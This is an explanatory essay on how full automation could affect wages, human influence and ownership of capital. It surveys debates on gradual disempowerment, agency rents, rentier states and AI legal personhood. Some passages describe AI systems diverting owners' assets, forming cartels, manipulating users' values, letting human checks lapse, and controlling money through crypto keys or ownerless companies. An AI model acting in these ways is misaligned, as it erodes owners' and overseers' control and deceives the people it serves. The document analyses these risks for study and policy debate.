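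The argument is correct, but people often conclude too much from it. An hour of the person's work saves half an hour of the robot's, so if a robot costs $2 an hour, the company will pay the person at most $1. But packs now cost two cents each to assemble. Ignoring materials, that dollar buys 50 packs, ten times as many as the person could have assembled in the hour. This is why Trammell, writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), says that in the most straightforward models wages rise once machines can do everything. Labour's share of income still shrinks, because the number of robots can grow a thousandfold, far more than the number of people can.

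Cheap goods may not make up for low wages if materials, including land, become expensive. Food and housing need land, and so do solar farms and robot factories. If the owners of the solar farms and factories bid up the price of land, a worker earning a dollar an hour may not be able to pay rent, even if battery packs have become very cheap.

Companies might also turn down human work that seems worthwhile in theory. In the interview, Patel suggested that it would be hard to fit a person into production lines designed for AI systems, which work thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed that a person who did one-tenth of a job could reduce the speed or quality of the rest. The supplier plan had the same problem, since 600 of its 700 minutes went to waiting for human reviewers. Today this problem often protects workers, because a company may not trust AI with nine-tenths of a job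 if its mistakes would spoil the whole. If AI became good enough, companies would exclude people for the same reason.

### Goods that people want from people

Machines may be unable to fully replace people because customers want some things from a person. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft. Imas expects this sector to grow for the same reason that services grew when farming mechanised. As food became cheaper, people spent some of the savings on other things, and the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% today. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to people wanting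 different things as they get richer.

Imas also has experimental evidence that people treat human work differently. When participants bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its present level.

Trammell had already explained in his Forethought essay how such preferences could keep labour's share high, or even push it towards 100%. Someone with warehouses full of machine-made goods would rather have one concert ticket than twice as many goods. Machines would produce nearly everything, but the extra goods would be worth so little that most spending would go to the performers.

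He doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still get almost none of people's spending, because there are now cars and telephones to buy. Products have also lost sales to rivals even when nothing else counts as the same product. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might not go to a human singer's concert even if it is free.

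Imas responds that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were poor, and that today's very rich already spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal service. In a comment on his essay, Trammell replies that the rich did so in the Dark Ages too. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, and the share they spend on performers is still close to zero.

The sectors Imas has in mind include more than performers and employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of these people also do things that machines cannot yet do. Parents may pay a teacher for the human contact or because no machine can keep order in a classroom, and only the first reason would remain under full automation. In the interview, Imas said that the data needed to separate the two reasons do not exist. Patel raised the further problem that machines have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista, even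 though people buy from machines. Money that people spend on automated goods therefore need not come back to them as wages.

On present evidence, the relational sector is a good reason to expect plenty of jobs during a transition, but a weaker reason to expect work to keep providing most of people's income. Workers would also have a different kind of leverage, because a strike by tutors and tour guides would not interrupt essential services such as electricity.

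### The labour market in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general collapse in employment or labour's share of income. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, found no AI-driven fall in labour's share of American business income up to the first quarter of 2026, although Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in one measure of the business sector has recently reached 44%, above its historical range of 20% to 40%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, found that between November 2022 and June 2026 employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mostly because companies hired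 fewer of them. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and they do not claim that AI caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, dispute that AI was the cause. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew through December 2025 in both exposed and less exposed jobs. The Bank of Canada did find a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations, again because people had difficulty getting hired, not because of layoffs. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report that French companies, in a survey of about 7,000 in early 2026, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

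Steady employment is reassuring about the present, but it is weak evidence about which theory of full automation is right. In the example with 100 tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 82 of them, so a worker looking back from that point would see only rising wages. A better warning sign would be experienced workers losing their jobs in one occupation and finding that pay is falling in the occupations they move to, as more people compete for the remaining human tasks.

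## How an economy that does not need people could stop serving them

If machines took over the last human tasks, people would lose their wages, and companies and governments would lose a practical reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument for gradual disempowerment on the second loss. They think it could permanently deprive humanity of influence, and perhaps lead to extinction, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

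### Why economies serve people now

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because thousands of farmers, dockers and baristas earn a living by supplying it.
2. Two things keep these systems on people's side. One is explicit control, which people exercise on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for it. The other is implicit, and comes from the systems' need for human work and thought.
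3. If the systems need people less, both supports weaken. A strike by workers whom a company has already replaced costs it nothing, and it no longer has to keep its town pleasant enough to attract engineers.
4. AI will follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. If it pays the battery maker to pollute the river, a human manager may hesitate or feel ashamed, while an AI system that pursues profit may find every saving of this kind.
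5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Companies can use their wealth to change laws, for example, and the new laws can make them wealthier.
6. If all the systems drift away from people together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

The third step deserves the most scrutiny, because being needed has often done people little good. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, and medieval lords needed their peasants. Conversely, rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment is not good evidence of how people would fare in a society that needs nobody's work.

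Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed terrible crimes while depending on people. They argue that dependence still limited how bad conditions could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." This claim is easier to defend because it implies only that automation would remove a protection against the worst outcomes, not that those outcomes would follow.

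### Twice as rich, with a smaller say

American consumers' spending is about 70% of the country's output. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 70. Later it produces 1,000 and people consume 140. They are twice as rich, but their consumption is now only 14% of output. Most of the other 860 goes to data centres, mines and factories that supply other data centres, mines and factories.

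Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Household incomes and GDP would both look excellent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical version in which robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and share prices increasingly reflect how well robots serve other robots.

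However, a fall from 70% to 14% does not by itself prove that people have lost control. In today's economy, the other 30 goes mostly to investment and government, and people make most of the decisions about how to spend it. If people owned the machines in the later economy, they might choose to reinvest the 860, like a family that lives on a seventh of its income and saves the rest. They would still be in charge if they could change their minds, for example by deciding to consume 500 the following year and having the factories switch to making what they wanted.

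*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) likewise counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. It adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

The figure of 1,000 might also overstate what the economy produces. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies will use AI for work that nobody verifies because checking it is too expensive or impossible. Some of this work will use up resources and look useful, but its benefits will be "counterfeit".

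### When land and energy run short

Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Businesses might also stop making goods for people when those goods need a lot of these resources, because selling to machines would be more profitable.

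In the same imaginary economy, this could happen to people whose incomes keep rising. Suppose the economy has a fixed 100 units of land and similar resources, and payments for their use always make up 10% of all income. People need 35 of those units for food, housing and heating.

| | Now | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| What people can spend | 70 | 140 | 280 |
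| Price of one unit of resources | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of the 35 units people need | 3.5 | 35 | 350 |

In the second column, people spend a quarter of their money on the resources they need, up from a twentieth, and they still live well. In the third column, they have four times as much money as at the start but can't afford the resources they need. A government that tracked only incomes would see steady improvement.

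The example leaves out better technology, which might let people live on far fewer than 35 units. It also implies that people own little of the land, since resource owners receive 1,000 in the third column and people can spend only 280. If people owned the land, its rising price would make them rich.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said he expects this stage to come late. Life might be very comfortable for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling, until something basic runs short, perhaps land or power. He imagines a society that has come to see a family living on its own acre as decadent, because the same energy could run millions of digital minds. The family would then need political protection as well as money.

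### How governments and culture feed back

Governments also need people. Most rely on taxes from people's work, and all need soldiers, police officers and clerks who will carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has good reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to shoot. If AI supplied the revenue, the surveillance and the weapons, these reasons would weaken.

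This adds risk to the obvious economic remedy, which is to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money just as it stopped depending on them. The economy would serve people only if the state made it do so, and the state itself would be under pressure. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Automated companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising to win support for more automation, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes.

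Culture could also stop serving people. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such a belief no matter how much it harmed people.

The researcher Tom Davidson finds the point about culture convincing, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025) he raised a problem with the feedback argument. The three systems start out serving people fairly well, so it isn't clear why they wouldn't help one another continue to do so. Voters who control a government can use it to protect their incomes, and people with incomes can pay for newspapers and political parties. Feedback makes a change larger, but something else has to determine its direction. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will determine it, because companies and countries that keep people involved will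 lose to those that don't.

### States that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. The usual example is a government that taxes people lightly and uses oil revenue to fund itself and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that AI could make every industry resemble oil extraction, because owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers.

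Michael Ross provided the best-known evidence in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between natural resources and authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on its resources. Countries generally did not, and some of the results suggested that resources helped democracy.

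Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long history as a single period obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. They found that after governments gained control of their oil, oil wealth did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

Oil money may mainly help rulers keep unchecked power they already have. That would be somewhat reassuring for countries that are democracies when AI revenue arrives. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. But the comparison with oil could understate the danger, because even a ruler with unlimited oil money needs human police and soldiers, while a ruler with capable AI might not.

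Oil states also show that people can have little political power without being poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a good deal of oil money on jobs and services for citizens, whose situation is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them, but this is wrong about Saudis and Omanis.

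### If every AI did what its owner wanted

If developers solved the technical problem of alignment, so that each AI system did what its owner wanted, it would be hard to see why the owners would let the economy stop serving them.

Paul Christiano put this objection to Andrew Critch in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He agreed that a company with obedient AI would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. But he asked at what point it would use its resources against its own shareholders. He argued that if food and oxygen were running out, an AI chief executive that served the shareholders would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity, and would tell the board what was happening.

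Critch answered with a story about an AI chief executive that follows its board's instructions throughout. At first, the AI regularly meets with the board to check that it has understood what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip more and more of them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

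Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, and the losses compounded, practically nothing would be left. That would not happen if people or other AI systems detected and corrected the losses along the way.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is misaligned, and that preventing this is a central aim of alignment research. That part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "misaligned", but the two also disagreed about how much a company or country gives up by continuing to serve people.

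Christiano thought that spending some income instead of reinvesting it would cost an owner very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has fallen by about a third (Christiano's rough figure was a half), but the owner is almost 7,000 times as rich.

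This calculation covers the cost of consuming but not the cost of consulting people, which was what worried Critch. If two countries start with equal economies and one gives up two percentage points of growth a year to keep people in its decisions, its economy will be about half the size of its rival's after 35 years. If it gives up a tenth of a percentage point, its economy will be 97% as large. Nobody knows which growth loss is closer to the truth.

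An owner could avoid most of the cost by letting the AI run the company at full speed and asking only for the proceeds. Christiano's objection depends on the AI being aligned well enough to hand over those proceeds even after years without supervision. His own story about perfect reports describes how hard that might be to achieve.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, doubted that governments would allow such a disaster. He argued that the United States, its main allies and China produce a large part of the world's output and already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers, he added, would warn leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. Critch nevertheless saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control and go extinct this century. By 2024, in a passage quoted by Kulveit and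 colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

In 2025 Davidson applied the objection to whole societies. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, because the people who own the machines and run the state would no longer need them. But he calls this a concentration of power among people. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could also lose power if their AI systems were truthful. He argues that there are few of these leaders, that they deal with one another repeatedly, that AI could help them reach agreements, and that the change would be slow enough for people to study it and respond. His guess is that a future in which everyone lost power even though alignment had been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

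For citizens without influence, it may make little difference whether AI systems or a few wealthy owners hold power, but the remedies differ. Better alignment would help if AI systems were acting against human instructions. It could make things worse if a small group of owners held power, because their systems would carry out their instructions more reliably.

### What the owners might do anyway

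Kulveit replied to Davidson that it matters whom the AI obeys. A government's AI systems might serve an institution, such as the tax office, rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how they are spent. Ministers could similarly end up signing whatever the AI drafted. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and other people in government would resist.

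Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I, who fought Parliament, and Louis XVI were both beheaded, and later British kings gave up power partly because they had learned from these examples. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, since it makes the monarchy's loss of power look more like a forcible takeover. But Kulveit's point about institutions still holds, because even now no minister can make a large bureaucracy do exactly what he or she wants.

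Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a ruler who accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases with the ruler's domain afterward. If enough rulers accept such deals, the rest face pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Even if they agreed to stop, they would still argue over how to divide the benefits.

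Davidson himself suggested how agreements between countries could fail. Each country would want to inspect the other's AI before trusting it to keep a promise, but an inspection would reveal secrets, so both might refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Davidson. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers, because people would voluntarily give them more and more power.

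*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This seems a real weakness, because the changes they predict could cause an interruption. Millions of voters who had lost their jobs might well elect a government that would halt or slow automation.

### Could people come to want it?

Voters and owners might not resist if AI changed what they wanted. Economists usually take preferences as given, but Kulveit argued that culture largely creates them. He pointed out that anonymous social media accounts can influence the opinions of the world's richest man, although the people who run them have almost no money.

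Davidson sketched how this might happen with AI. In his scenario, people choose systems that flatter them, companies stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings, and it becomes fashionable to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future. He found it more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He noted that AI systems have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that this honesty might carry over to other subjects. A commenter added that even if groups favouring human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, their content might be nearly as engaging as the other 99%.

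*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between individual users and Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. They also became more common over time, for uncertain reasons. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, so a company that trained its models on those ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

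The study also suggests how the effect could reach the economy before AI can work alone. People who use AI assistants may outcompete people who do not. If the assistants also shift their users' values, a growing share of important work will reflect the shifted values. But the study measured effects in conversations, which are only limited evidence about who would control an economy.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study an AI system that can only give advice. Such a system gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. It is therefore not enough to test before release that no single answer can do much harm.

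Suppose the battery maker's owner checks every recommendation at first, then 10% fewer after each month in which nothing goes wrong. After a year without problems, the owner checks 28% of them, and after two years, 8%. The adviser then has more influence than at the start, even though nobody has given it new powers.

Tracking this process across an economy would require a measure of human influence, and none exists yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) concluded that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Duvenaud said in 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

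### Duvenaud's odds

Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because educated and free citizens made countries richer and stronger. Once machines do the producing and fighting, he expects governments to find such citizens a burden. People without jobs would have plenty of time to protest, and if everyone lives on payments from a fixed budget, each group can gain only at another's expense.

Wiblin said this would seem to give people more political power, especially if they had AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict people's freedom for that reason, and would no longer need them to move about freely for work. He conceded that people might persuade the government to increase the total amount available to them, and that he had no decisive argument against humans living on a small share of the machines' output forever.

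He put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether through gradual disempowerment or another route. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some influence gradually before an alignment failure or a faster takeover.

The estimate also depends heavily on what he values. He said it would fall to between 5% and 10% if he counted a future full of thriving, competing AI beings as a good one. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem gives no probability, and its authors say they are very uncertain. The profile notes that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy. The danger it describes is that people could hand over control unintentionally and in a way that few of them would endorse.

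## Whether owning the capital keeps people in control

Whether owning capital keeps people in control depends on what an owner can do with a company that only AI systems understand. Owners seem safer than people who live on government payments, which could stop, because owners receive the profits and can tell companies what to do. Humans own practically all capital today, so many of those who expect full automation assume that humans will stay in charge of it.

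### A share certificate and an off switch

A baker who owns her shop has a right to its income and a legal right to decide what it bakes. She can also direct it in practice, because she is there every morning and knows how to bake. In larger companies, these three often belong to different people. An investor with non-voting shares in a battery maker receives dividends but has no say in the company's decisions. A founder with special voting shares can direct the company while receiving a small part of the profits. Someone could own every share and still be unable to direct the company in practice, for example if an AI system ran it and the owner could not tell whether the system had obeyed an order to stop polluting a river.

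In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) argue that disputes over how to share the wealth of an automated economy are mainly about how much control over capital people should get along with the income. As an extreme case, they imagine that each citizen owns valuable equipment fitted with a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and would be very risky for critical infrastructure. But such owners could switch off part of the economy themselves, much as workers do when they strike, whereas ordinary shareholders would have to ask a manager to do it.

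Most people who own shares today have little direct control over the companies they own. A nurse may have a pension fund that holds an index fund that holds shares in a battery maker, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that investors can mostly only prevent the worst abuses, because company managers know the business from the inside and care about it far more than an investor with stakes in hundreds of others. He expects managers' advantage over investors to grow when the managers are AI systems that think faster, know more and run businesses in industries their investors don't understand. People could then permanently lose practical control while still owning nearly everything.

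But shareholders have faced this problem for more than a century and have still profited greatly from companies they could not have run themselves.

### What a manager can keep

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the manager as the agent. An agency rent is what the agent gains at the principal's expense because the principal cannot fully observe or direct the agent.

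Suppose the battery maker's owner wants a new coating line, which would be worth $130 million to the company. It will cost either $60 million or $100 million, with equal odds, and only the manager will know which. If the owner budgets $100 million, the line always gets built, but the manager can pocket $40 million whenever the cost is low. The owner gains $30 million, and the manager's rent averages $20 million. If the owner budgets $60 million, the manager pockets nothing, but the line gets built only half the time. The owner then gains $35 million on average, so the tight budget is the better choice. An owner who could see the true cost would gain $50 million on average.

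So the manager's secret costs the owner $15 million, but the owner is much better off than with no manager. A cleverer manager wouldn't change these figures, because the calculation already assumes the manager fully exploits the owner's ignorance.

The economist Robin Hanson used this point against Christiano's *What failure looks like*. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) argues that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as possible, yet these agents still collect only modest rents. Agents cause trouble when they hide what they know and do, when nobody else can do their job, or when they coordinate easily with one another. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king who needs advisers, and doubts that the boy would be worse off choosing from a more capable group. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to explain why.

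A 2020 review of this literature agreed that it offers little support for a catastrophe caused by agency rents alone. But the reviewers found that the models leave out most of what people fear from AI. The models almost always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, as the battery maker's owner knows that the manager might pocket $40 million. They also assume that courts will enforce the contract. After a long search, which included asking specialists, the reviewers found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. So economists have not found smarter agents to be more dangerous, as Hanson says, but they have hardly studied agents that are smarter than their principals.

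Christiano told the reviewers that he did not expect unusually large rents. His concern was that ordinary rents would make AI systems rich as a group, so that humanity would have a competitor for the first time. The theory does not cover what agents later do with their money. If a regent saved his salary for ten years and then deposed the young king, the model would count only the salary as the cost of employing him. Hanson accepted that AI systems might save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, but he treated this as a separate and well-known worry.

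Competition could keep the rents down. If two managers know that the coating line will cost $60 million, they will underbid each other until neither makes much. AI systems are easy to copy, so an owner might have thousands of bidders to choose from. But copies of the same model may easily avoid competing with each other, and several models in the vending-machine games formed cartels without being told to.

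The law is also a weaker check on AI agents than on human ones. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both the economics of principals and agents and the law of agency to AI. An owner can sue a dishonest human manager, who might lose a house and a career. An AI system has no property or career to lose, so the owner would have to sue its developer, if anyone.

### Two per cent a year

Modest rents add up if managers take them every year. Suppose AI managers divert 2% of their owners' assets annually. After *t* years the owners have a fraction e^(−0.02*t*) of what they would otherwise have had, which falls to half in about 35 years. Halving would take almost 350 years at 0.2% a year and about seven at 10%.

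The owners might never notice the diversion, because they would still be getting richer. If their assets would otherwise have grown by 7% a year, they would become about five times as rich in those 35 years instead of about eleven times. Comparing their manager with others would not help if all the managers diverted 2%. If the managers invested the diverted money at the same return, they would by then control as much as the owners.

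Hedge funds have traditionally charged about two per cent to manage their clients' money, plus a share of any profits, so the figure is not outlandish. But the clients agree to the fee and can withdraw their money, and a human fund manager eventually spends the fee or leaves it to other people. The calculation is worrying only if AI systems can keep what they divert and use it for their own purposes.

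### What happened to the landowners

Millidge's main evidence is historical. In almost every society before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital and ran the government. Industry needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways, so the landowners seemed best placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they were a minor force, even in countries that never had a political revolution.

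Part of his explanation is that the landowners had no idea how much a cotton mill would earn on their land. They had a good idea of how much wheat a field would yield, so they could set a farm's rent to take nearly all the surplus. But a landlord who got twice the farm rent from a mill owner might have been delighted, even if the mill earned a hundred times as much as the farm. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital that today's investors will misjudge in the same way.

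The landowners could have avoided this by selling some of their land and buying a share of everything else. Today, anyone can do this cheaply with an index fund. Millidge replies that index funds hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. If the economy grows by 20% a year and the companies in the index by 10%, the index's share of the economy halves in eight years. Founders can also keep most of the shares in a company that needs little outside money, as the founders of some internet companies did.

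The last point has not applied well to AI so far. Data centres and chips cost so much that AI companies have had to sell large stakes to investors, and some of the biggest spenders are already in broad stock index funds. An AI-run start-up that rents its computing by the hour might need much less money from investors.

Millidge also says that incumbents cannot keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all of the new value. This is true in the very long run, but how quickly their share falls depends on how much of the new value they lose. If incumbents get only half of the new value from their capital each time the economy doubles, their share falls by a quarter per doubling. After ten doublings, they are 58 times as rich but own only about 6% of an economy a thousand times as large, which leaves them fairly unimportant. If they lose just 1% of the new value, their share takes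 about 138 doublings to halve, and no economy on Earth could double that many times.

The history has other explanations too. Cheap American grain hurt British landowners in the late nineteenth century, and heavy inheritance taxes hurt them later, after voters had gained the power to impose such taxes. Some families stayed rich. The Duke of Westminster's ancestors owned fields that became some of London's most expensive streets, and his fortune is still one of the largest in Britain. But even the families that kept their money lost the control over government that had once come with it.

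### From one per cent to half

Losing control of a small share of wealth is more serious if that share grows faster than the rest. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all assets for their own purposes, and people control 99%. If the AI-controlled assets grow faster by *g* a year, continuously compounded, the ratio of AI-controlled to human-controlled assets after *t* years is (1/99)·e^(*gt*). The two holdings are equal when *t* = ln(99)/*g*.

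| Growth advantage per year | Years to reach half, starting at 1% | Years to reach half, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 921 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 92 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 18 |

The growth advantage matters far more than how much AI systems start with, because starting with a hundredth as much only doubles the time. People would also see little change for a long time. With an advantage of 10 percentage points, the AI-controlled share is only about 7% after 20 years.

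As Christiano argued against Critch, owners who spend some of their income grow their capital only slightly more slowly. If capital earns 20% a year and people spend 5% of that income, the capital of AI systems that spend nothing grows only about one percentage point a year faster. For that gap to reach 10 or 50 points, AI systems would have to find much better investments and keep people out of them. If the AI systems sold shares to the public, as growing companies often do, people would get part of the faster growth.

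Both calculations also assume that no wealth returns from AI systems to people. Suppose people lose 2% of their wealth to AI systems each year, and a government taxes AI-controlled wealth at 1% a year and gives the money to people. If all wealth earns the same return, people's share then settles at a third instead of falling to zero. This requires a government that can collect the tax, which is much less certain when AI systems do its accounting and policing.

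### An aristocrat's loyal industrialist

The blogger L Rudolf L expects almost the opposite of what happened to the landowners. He argues that existing capital will matter more than ever after AGI, because money will be able to buy talent, which it often can't do now. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far outdid it. Gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many do not want to work for whoever pays the most. Once AI systems are the best engineers, anyone with enough money can rent as many copies as they like, and a brilliant person with no money can no longer get ahead.

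In his reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Scott Alexander reasons that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays where it was when AGI arrived. He then gives eight reasons to doubt this. For example, large families divide fortunes, and if each heir has four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the original fortune. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth might also stop once the billionaires are immortal and no longer contribute anything. He considers it fairly likely that governments would then tax the fortunes away. He also mentions that AI could kill everyone, or change society so much that property loses its meaning.

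If L Rudolf L is right, people without capital would permanently lose their influence, a problem that Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality also raises. But at least some humans would stay in charge, whereas Millidge expects humans as a whole to lose their position.

The two disagree largely because they assume different things about who benefits from an AI system's skill. The mill owners of 1800 grew rich because they knew something the landowners did not, and they kept the proceeds. If they had handed all their profits to the landowners, the landowners would have kept control of Britain. An AI system that works entirely for its owner is like a mill owner who hands over the profits, while one with goals of its own is more like the real mill owners. The argument about the aristocracy therefore supports the claim that people should not count on their property to protect them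 if alignment is incomplete, but it is not independent evidence that aligned AI would dispossess its owners.

Millidge largely accepts this. He wants to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, do business and fund themselves, and he sees little direct commercial reason to build them when obedient systems would be more useful. He worries more that companies will gradually give their systems more autonomy, as some software companies have already begun to do.

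### Can an AI own anything?

AI systems are not legal persons under American law, so they cannot own property in their own name, though companies can. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that it is convenient to treat a corporation as a person for purposes such as making contracts and owning property (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

Someone might therefore get around the rule by setting up a company, writing its internal rules so that an AI agent makes every decision, and then taking no further part. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws the last human member could leave, so that the company would in effect own itself. Courts have not settled whether this works. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) says that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is exploring a type of company that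 an AI agent would run entirely. Hoel and Aguirre think this would give the agent the rights of a corporation in practice, and they want the law to require that people control AI systems.

An AI system could also direct investments through a trust, in which a trustee, who must be a person or a company, holds assets for someone else's benefit or, in some places, for a purpose. The trust's founder could instruct the trustee to follow the AI's investment decisions. The AI would then direct the money without owning it, for as long as the trustee and the courts allowed it.

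An AI can hold cryptocurrency without a trustee. Whoever has the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, and the network does not check whether that is a person. An AI agent with a key therefore has practical control of the money without any legal right to it. A court can order an exchange to freeze an account, and the issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can block those tokens, but neither can move bitcoin out of a wallet without the key.

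Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such bills or laws by June, when Oklahoma's House had already passed one 94 to 2. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) put the total since 2022 at 12 states by September, with laws in force in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI Law Wiki (2026) reported that Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

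The proposals differ in how much they would prevent:

- Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property independently and from serving as an officer, director or manager, as BeInCrypto describes it.
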